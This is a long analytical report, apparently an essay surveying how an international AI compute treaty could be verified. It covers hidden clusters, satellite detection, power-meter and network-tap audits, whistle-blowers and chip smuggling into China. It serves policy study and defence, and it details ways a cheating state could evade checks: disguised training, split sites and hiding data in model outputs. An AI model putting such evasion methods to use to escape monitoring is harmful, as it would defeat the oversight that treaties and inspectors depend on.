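But most of this compute belongs to companies that aren't hiding it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Only three of the 86 mapped sites are in China, a gap that Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to estimate China's total compute in two ways, from the supply of chips and from the demand for them. The demand-side version of *How Much Compute Does China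 Have?* allows 45,000 H100-equivalents for surveillance, military and industrial systems together. The author is least sure of this number because military use of AI leaves "essentially no public trace".

American inspectors would therefore know least about China, the country they would most want to check. Chinese inspectors would have an easier time finding American data centres, because American companies announce them to investors and apply for permits in public.

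### Deliberate hiding

Most of these measurements cover owners who did not try to hide their computing power. A government that tried could disguise or suppress many of the signs. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible, and they note that researchers have hardly studied the subject.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a government is comparatively unlikely to hide a frontier cluster under the sea, because it would be so difficult to build and maintain. Hidden sites on land are a more serious concern, according to the paper.

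Their discussion of maintenance also applies to hidden clusters on land. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A technician has to unplug a part or clean a cable to fix some common faults. A large hidden cluster would therefore need permanent staff, any of whom might reveal its existence.

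In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect whistle-blowers and records of who has held each chip to remain useful even when a developer splits its work among small clusters that satellites would miss. But whistle-blowers can be slow, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need far fewer people and far less time than that programme did.

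*Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines that the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to put their AI chips in data centres that each can audit. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a blogger who helped with the writing. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, the group thinks China could probably keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This second estimate comes from a passage quoted by a reader under *Additional research for Plan A*.

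These are educated guesses, and the group says its members disagreed about them. Even a small percentage of a huge stock is a lot of chips. The same reader gives the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers them later. If those chips could all work on one training run, they would exceed the threshold of even the loosest proposed ban, 10^27 FLOP, in about 19 days.

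The group is less worried than that calculation suggests. It thinks a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A secret run can break a treaty long before it gives anyone a decisive lead. The risk then depends largely on whether the hidden project can also get better algorithms.

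### What a hidden cluster could train

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second under favourable assumptions, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a more typical speed is 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. DeepSeek-V3's final training run suggests that this estimate is about right, or slightly high. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress that the run took 2,788,000 chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified for the Chinese market. The run needed roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 per second.

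To find out how long a hidden cluster needs to break a treaty, divide the treaty's limit by the cluster's speed. Ten thousand H100s manage 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second between them. They reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The other combinations work the same way:

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Visible to satellites? | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban in Scher and colleagues) | Time to 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Time to 10^27 FLOP (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) |
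|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless hidden | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | No | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most vulnerable to hidden clusters, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s could break its ban in a month and satellites would probably miss it. The draft therefore relies on registering and tracking chips, with satellites only as a possible backup. Its registration limit of 16 H100s looks safer. A cluster of that size would need five years to reach the banned level at the more realistic speed, compared with two years at the optimistic speed.

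The limits of 10^27 FLOP are much easier to police. A country breaking them would need roughly 100,000 H100s for most of a year, and other countries would have a good chance of noticing a 100 MW site in that time. Negotiators could choose a limit because violations would be easy to detect, just as they left underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban because those were hard to detect. But such a limit is only useful if the AI systems below it are safe, and Scher and colleagues chose a strict limit because they doubt that.

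A limit on large training runs would not stop every military use of AI. Researchers used 16 of Nvidia's A800 chips to train a Chinese model for analysing satellite images, according to The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026). CNBC linked the model to a satellite that Iran reportedly used to watch American bases, though there is no proof that Iran used the model. Such systems would be a bigger problem for a treaty meant to preserve the military balance than for one against superintelligence, which could allow them.

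All but the largest of these hidden clusters are much smaller than those companies run openly. Google's data centre in Omaha has about 199,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, so a cluster of 10,000 would have about a twentieth of its computing speed. Some sites draw more than 1,000 MW. The record for a single site's computing speed has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the ratio between the record and the speed of a hidden cluster of fixed size grows about 11-fold in two years.

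That comparison is reassuring only while the open race continues. If a treaty shut down or restricted the giant data centres, an unmonitored cluster of 10,000 chips could be among the most powerful that anyone could use freely.

### A moving target

All the times in the table assume that the dangerous amount of compute stays the same, but better algorithms keep reducing it. Suppose a model takes a month to train on 10,000 H100s today, which is at the edge of what satellites can detect. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, the same training would take a month on 1,000 H100s in about two years, and on 100 in a little over four, few enough to fit in a single shipping container.

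Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling even faster, about 13-fold a year. If the compute needed for training fell at that rate, the number of chips required would drop from 10,000 to 1,000 in less than 11 months.

However, Epoch AI measured the price of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or when developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The compute needed to train a capable model from scratch has probably fallen more slowly. But a treaty violator might not have to start from scratch, since it could also train a model to imitate an existing one.

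The evaluation organisation METR looked at training more directly in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). Pretraining is the main stage of training, and loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated from OpenAI's published record of its own models that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, would have predicted a slowdown.

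A treaty threshold based on older trends is therefore hard to trust. The record doesn't show how quickly the threshold would have to fall, because loss can improve through larger training runs as well as better algorithms. It also covers only one company's models, tested on that company's own code.

A treaty might slow the trend, because researchers would have less of the compute they need to test new algorithms and companies would have less reason to pay for the work. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a ban on such research could achieve. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests that some cheap measures would help but that stopping progress completely might take authoritarian ones. It adds that if university-scale hardware became enough to train a dangerous AI, agreements that don't depend on trust would become impossible, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

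Satellites detect a site's heat, but newer chips do more calculations for the same heat, so better hardware also makes computing power easier to hide. At Google's Omaha site, 10 MW currently supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents. By late 2028, if Epoch AI's projections are right, it will support about 23,000. A building just small enough to escape notice will then hold nearly three times as much computing power. Tracking new chips would limit this problem, because a hidden site would have to keep using the chips it had when the treaty began.

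### Many sites, and longer thinking

A developer may be able to split training across several smaller buildings. With newer, low-bandwidth training methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine their changes. If little efficiency is lost, ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could do the work of one site with 10,000 and reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Inspectors would have to find 1 MW buildings instead of a 10 MW one.

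Splitting a project across several sites also gives inspectors more chances to find it. If each of ten sites independently had a 5% chance of discovery, inspectors would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. They could then trace the others through shared staff, suppliers or network connections. Low-bandwidth training probably hampers detection by satellite much more than detection through informants or sales records. It could also make chips that a treaty doesn't cover more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave open whether large numbers of ordinary gaming chips could be used for a violation.

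A limit on training also doesn't cover the gains a developer can get by running a model for longer. A model can often solve a harder problem if it writes out more steps of reasoning, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. A government could copy an existing model to a hidden site and get better results this way without another training run.

By a rough calculation, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could run more than 10,000 copies of a model like DeepSeek-V3 at once, in a building that would probably go unnoticed in satellite images. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to produce one. Chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training, but even at a tenth of their useful training speed, the 1,000 H100s would produce about 540,000 tokens per second, enough for each copy to produce 50 per second.

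Rules on computing speed deal with this better than limits on total training FLOP, because they apply to a cluster however its owner uses it. The registration rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues has this advantage, but inspectors would still have to find the cluster.

The IAEA can use the same basic quantities of nuclear material for decades, whereas a compute treaty might have to revise its threshold every year or two. Experts disagree about how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change, and better designs can't keep reducing the amount threefold every year.

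### Does AI lack bottlenecks and traces?

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that inspections like the IAEA's could not work for AI. Nuclear weapons, they write, require special materials that are hard to get and that inspectors can detect from tiny traces. They call AI "difficult, if not impossible, to contain" because it is software with countless uses.

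The first half of the comparison is mostly wrong for large AI models, which need specialised chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Uranium ore is far more widespread. Afina and Lewis mention that training can take supercomputers with tremendous processing power, but they don't consider controlling the supply of those machines.

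Their point about traces is stronger, because chips leave no trace comparable to uranium particles. A data centre gives off heat only while it is running, and once the owner has removed the chips, inspectors can learn little from the empty building about what the chips calculated.

However, satellites can detect the heat from a data centre. Uranium particles aren't visible from space, so they only help inspectors confirm a suspicion after someone has told them where to look. An unknown 100 MW data centre is therefore probably easier to find than some of the nuclear facilities that governments have hidden.

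Afina and Lewis are right about finished models, since neither satellites nor chip records would detect someone copying one. A compute treaty has to stop the training run, because inspectors can do little about the resulting file.

The size of a data center therefore determines whether nuclear or bioweapon treaties are the better comparison. At 100 MW, inspectors could look for a large industrial site and question a short list of suppliers, which resembles nuclear inspection and is in some ways easier. At 1 MW or less, they would be looking for an ordinary building with ordinary air conditioning, and would depend on informants almost as much as those who searched for Soviet biological weapons.

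## Engineering studies: checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors who know where every chip is still have to find out what the chips are calculating. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model.) Each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, including the code, the data and saved copies of the model. A verifier would then repeat a few parts of the run and check that the results match. Many later designs use some version of this idea.

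### One check, step by step

Suppose a developer declares a 60-day training run on 10,000 chips and saves a copy of the model every hour, which divides the run into 1,440 stretches. The chips can log a hash of the model instead of the whole model. A hash is a short string of characters that a formula computes from a file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash.

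An inspector picks a chip at random and reads the hash that the chip logged at 2 p.m. on day 23. The developer must produce a saved copy of the model with the same hash. A secure computer loads the copy from 1 p.m., repeats the next hour of training on the same data and compares the result with the 2 p.m. copy. If the two match, the chip was doing the declared work. A chip that spent that hour on a secret model would have logged a hash that matches nothing in the developer's record.

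If the developer falsified 5% of the stretches, inspectors who checked 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. Those checks would take about 4% as much computing as the original run, and checking shorter stretches would take even less.

Deciding who owns the secure computer is harder. The computer needs the developer's code, data and model, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, and the inspectors have to trust its results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

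Checks like this one also support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. The 10,000 chips in the example provide 14.4 million chip-hours over 60 days. If the developer can account for 97% of them, the other 432,000 could still supply about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the realistic speed used earlier. That is below the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but about 60 times the level at which a run needs permission.

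### Why counting is not enough

Nuclear inspectors can rely on weighing enriched uranium because its weight doesn't depend on how its owner plans to use it. But inspectors who count the chips in a building learn only how much computing the owner could do.

Permitted and forbidden computing can look very similar. Answering a customer's question takes the same arithmetic as the first part of a training step, when the model predicts the next token. An inspector may be able to detect the rest of the step, which adjusts the model's parameters, but detecting it wouldn't prove a violation, because most draft treaties allow some training. For the first few days, a lawful run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP could be identical to an unlawful run of 2 × 10^24. A developer could also describe one long run as two short ones, so inspectors would need to check whether the second started from the result of the first.

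Warheads are a closer comparison to chips than uranium is, because an inspector who measures a warhead in detail may learn how to build it. One solution is to compare each warhead with a "golden copy", an object that both sides have already accepted as genuine. The method in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) counts neutrons only within narrow windows and never records a full spectrum, so that the inspector learns as little as possible beyond whether the two match. Unlike warheads, however, chips can switch from lawful to unlawful work in seconds.

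### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues recommend combining several methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | What it could show | Access it needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code, model and data a chip used, in the most detail | Chips that both sides trust | Designs that can withstand a state; old chips may need replacing |
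| Network taps | Whether the data on the cables fits the declared work | Devices on the cables, and a secure place to analyse the data | Suitable taps, analysis methods and trusted computers |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work explains all the computing | Sensors at the chips, and trusted computers to repeat some work | Tamper-proof enclosures and better models of power use |
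| Whistle-blower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | A safe way for staff to report | Evidence of how well they would work |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Conversations with staff | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | No cooperation from the inspected state | Evidence that other countries can check |

The three layers that depend on staff and spies could start soon because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet. The assessment draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.

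Several imperfect verification layers can work well together. If three layers each miss 30% of violations, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss a given violation less than 3% of the time. But some of the failures would probably be related. Network taps and power meters would depend on the same guards, and a government that can silence whistle-blowers can also tell its staff what to say in interviews.

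### Features inside the chip

Some AI chips already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can run approved code and issue a signed statement of what it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the technology as still needing research before a treaty could rely on it. The version on Nvidia's H100 chip could not cover work spread across several chips, which includes all large training runs, although Nvidia planned to add that ability in its next generation.

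Trust in the manufacturer is a harder problem. China would have good reason to doubt a security feature that an American company designed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) points out that researchers have built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing the trace chemicals in its silicon, without adding any circuitry. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear researchers spent thirty years trying to make electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

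Scher and Thiergart describe a similar difficulty with chips that report their own location. A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. But it signs its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Measuring power from outside

A sensor on the power cable avoids this problem, because the chip's owner cannot alter its readings with software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power supply of an H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their program distinguished training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained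 on. Training was particularly easy to recognise because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's parameters.

They then tried to disguise training in four ways, and tested the program on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and mixed the training with ordinary question-answering. The program caught 48% to 88% of those recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At the upper end, a month's training would take more than three months.

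Gargiulo and Kulp also describe a test by Rahman and Tajdari that used the chip's own readings instead of an external sensor. The test averaged 98% accuracy across 20 disguises but caught the hardest one only 43% of the time. The owner's software reports those readings, so a cheating owner could replay old ones.

These programs have to be trained on examples of cheating. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 chip and built a system to raise an alarm when the chip did anything else. The system detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

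That result depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson slipped 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples that set the alarm's sensitivity, the system missed every sample from the best-disguised run. It still caught undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised training would not have revealed the fault. Kimpson compares this to warhead verification, where the hard part is proving that the warhead used as a reference is genuine. The experiment also used only one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than today's largest, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

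It is much harder to tell from power use *how much* a chip has computed. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. Suppose the owner declares 100 operations that could each use between 1 and 2 units of energy, and the meter shows 200 units. The owner may have run only the declared operations at 2 units each, or run them at 1 unit each along with 100 secret ones.

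*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this uncertainty on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a verifier with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A less extreme schedule, designed to use the same energy as honest work, still hid work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity. The upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% when the verifier could repeat the declared work under known conditions and the strictest of the paper's other restrictions applied.

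Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on the treaty. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% would be equivalent to 5,900 chips, which could break the 10^24 ban in about five days but would need 13 years to reach 10^27.

A treaty would also need to monitor whole data centres. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers tested a detector that could find training hidden among ordinary work. But they used simulated power readings, so the detector still needs to be tested in a real data centre.

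### Auditing the traffic

Cankaya's design instead records the data going in and out of a group of chips. When a customer sends a question to a monitored data centre, the inspectors' network tap copies the question and the answer. It turns them into hashes and sends only the hashes out of the building. The owner receives the same hashes through a fibre splitter and checks that they contain no secrets. The splitter is only fused glass, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

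Months later, the inspectors choose a hash at random. The owner must put the original data and the model into a sealed facility on the site, where each side has its own computer. Both computers repeat the calculation and check whether the data match the hash and whether the treaty allowed the model and its use. A result leaves the facility only if both computers produce it. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the owner fails the audit. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, either the owner lied or something broke, and the two sides have to investigate.

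Neither side has to trust the other's chips in this design. But an audit only works if the computers can repeat a calculation exactly, and different chips round numbers slightly differently. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced models' answers down to the last bit with software that imitates several types of Nvidia chip. Repeating a training run is harder because thousands of chips constantly exchange results.

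The owner could also hide messages in the model's answers. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the pattern of choices can carry a code. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that audits would leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token, compared with about 17 without them. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

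The device in that paper would stop results from leaving the data centre, but not directly stop anyone from computing them. It does not exist yet. A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100,000. Commercial equipment already handles such speeds, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

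The inspected state has the opposite worry, that the inspectors' equipment will leak its secrets. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that this doesn't show a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state. Harack is more optimistic, arguing in an April 2026 Lawfare article that cryptography would let the United States or China run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result correct without revealing the data. Cankaya would switch to such proofs once they are mature. They don't seem ready yet, since Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can, with little computation, pass one type of proof meant to verify a real model's answers.

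### Asking the staff

Whistle-blowers could reveal violations that no sensor would detect, such as banned research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including whistle-blowers and search warrants. It acknowledges that publishing such work may also help people who want to cheat.

Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistle-blowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 500 people has a 1% chance per year of reporting a violation, someone will almost certainly report it within a year. With 20 people, the chance that anyone reports it in that time is 18%.

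In a closed country, even 1% may be far too high. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed at least 35,000 people for about 17 years before its first major defection, which is roughly one defection per 600,000 years of work. At that rate, a project with 500 staff would average one defection every 1,200 years. The comparison is crude, but a treaty should probably not depend mainly on whistle-blowers.

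### Inspectors instead of devices

Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods in their report would need years of research. Yet Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. The two claims are compatible because the treaty gives inspectors much more access. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the earlier report, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately.

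Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast cables inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text but would be too slow for the much larger amounts of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. An update to 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 44 hours to send at 10 megabits per second. A group's text output, at 2,000 tokens per second per chip, would need only about 8 megabits per second. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But training methods that need a hundred times less data would cut the 44 hours to less than half an hour, so the limit might not work for long.

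The transparency-security trade-off is at its worst when foreign inspectors work inside a country's best data centres, because more access means more exposure. Cankaya's design would still need guards on site to monitor who enters the building and which machines they touch, as well as sensors to check for hidden radio signals. Cankaya wants the verification equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s, which cost about $3 billion in 2025, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million.

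Switching the chips off is much simpler, because a chip without power computes nothing and a basic meter can show that it has no power. But Koopmanschap and Barten keep this as a last resort and do not assess the legal and commercial obstacles. The owner of those 100,000 chips would have $3 billion of idle equipment and would lose any income from it. Governments would also have to guard or destroy the chips, because an owner who turned them all back on could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

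### When to send inspectors

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 paper from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes letting data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. A new international organisation would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres routinely, and others when the data looked suspicious or a member asked.

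The proposal is based on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. States in two-party treaties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with more members used international inspectors about ten times as often, and those inspectors relied far more on remote monitoring. This shows what governments have been willing to accept, but not which system catches more cheating. A cheating state could also falsify its electricity data.

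Automatic inspections would need very few false alarms. Kimpson's system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and a real system would look for patterns across many chips before sending inspectors. Cankaya warns that a treaty would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating, but that a state could pass off real cheating as a fault if inspectors were too lenient. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm.

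Staffing would also be difficult. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Uppsala proposal also does not specify how sensitive the automatic triggers should be. Governments would probably have to bargain over that, as they did over the number of test-ban inspections.

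## Chip export controls as a test of tracking hardware

The strictest draft treaties would require inspectors to follow AI chips from the factory to a registered building. The closest thing to a trial of this is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced chips out of China. It has gone rather badly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. That estimate is very uncertain, and a treaty could avoid some of the causes of this failure.

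### Where chips come from and where they go missing

The supply chain starts with a few companies. TSMC uses ASML's machines to make the processors that Nvidia designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep a processor busy. American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The Biden administration offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

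Further along the supply chain, there are many more companies to watch. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to data centres and cloud companies worldwide. Most of the known smuggling happens at this stage, when an obscure buyer in South-East Asia orders servers and sends them on to China.

But chips have also leaked near the start of the supply chain. Huawei, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Treaty inspectors at the factory could have counted those chips, but they would also have had to notice that the buyers were fronts for Huawei.

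### Rules that kept changing

The first controls applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on the H800, the chip that DeepSeek used for V3. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the rule relied too heavily on connection speed and underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this mistake by adding up the speed of all the chips in a cluster.

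The United States tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence to export it. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. Since December 2025 the United States has allowed some sales of the more powerful H200, though not of the newer Blackwell generation. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant.

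Chip export controls are hard to interpret as a test of tracking hardware because the rules change every few months. Some of the chips in China are there because the US government allowed their export, so they can't count as failures of tracking.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with indictments and news reports about chips diverted from the legal supply chain, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that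 range, most of China's compute would be smuggled.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. A count of 100,000 confirmed smuggled chips would imply a true total of 125,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, but a million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's median guess for the detection rate is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

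Other estimates are similar but not really independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). Its researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI based much of its black-market model on it.

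Customs records are another way to check for smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest American prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Gaps like this can have innocent causes, such as two customs services classifying the same goods differently. But if these servers were smuggled, Chinese customs recorded them, and under a treaty China would have to hand over those records.

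### How smugglers got past the checks

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that Super Micro employees sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the orders with the buyer's electricity supply could have seen the mismatch.

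Several other cases follow the same pattern. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it can be to establish whether chips are missing at all. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000. It later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the rest, but did not say how many chips were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The missing chips make up 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases, so if Nvidia is right,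 the documented total falls to about 171,000. (Epoch AI's range already allows for this.)

Inspections with advance notice have also failed. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee quotes a report that smugglers who heard an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. An inspector who read only the labels would find nothing wrong, so treaty inspectors would have to identify the chips themselves.

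Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed it was happening and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, but conceded in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

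Nvidia had earlier called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible relative to global compute, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world total. But that is as much compute as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

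### Renting chips abroad

Until last month, a Chinese company could usually avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, rented servers in South-East Asia to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of the compute that Chinese companies use.

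The rental share is hard to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. That is the upper limit for all customers worldwide, and Chinese companies presumably rented only a small part of it.

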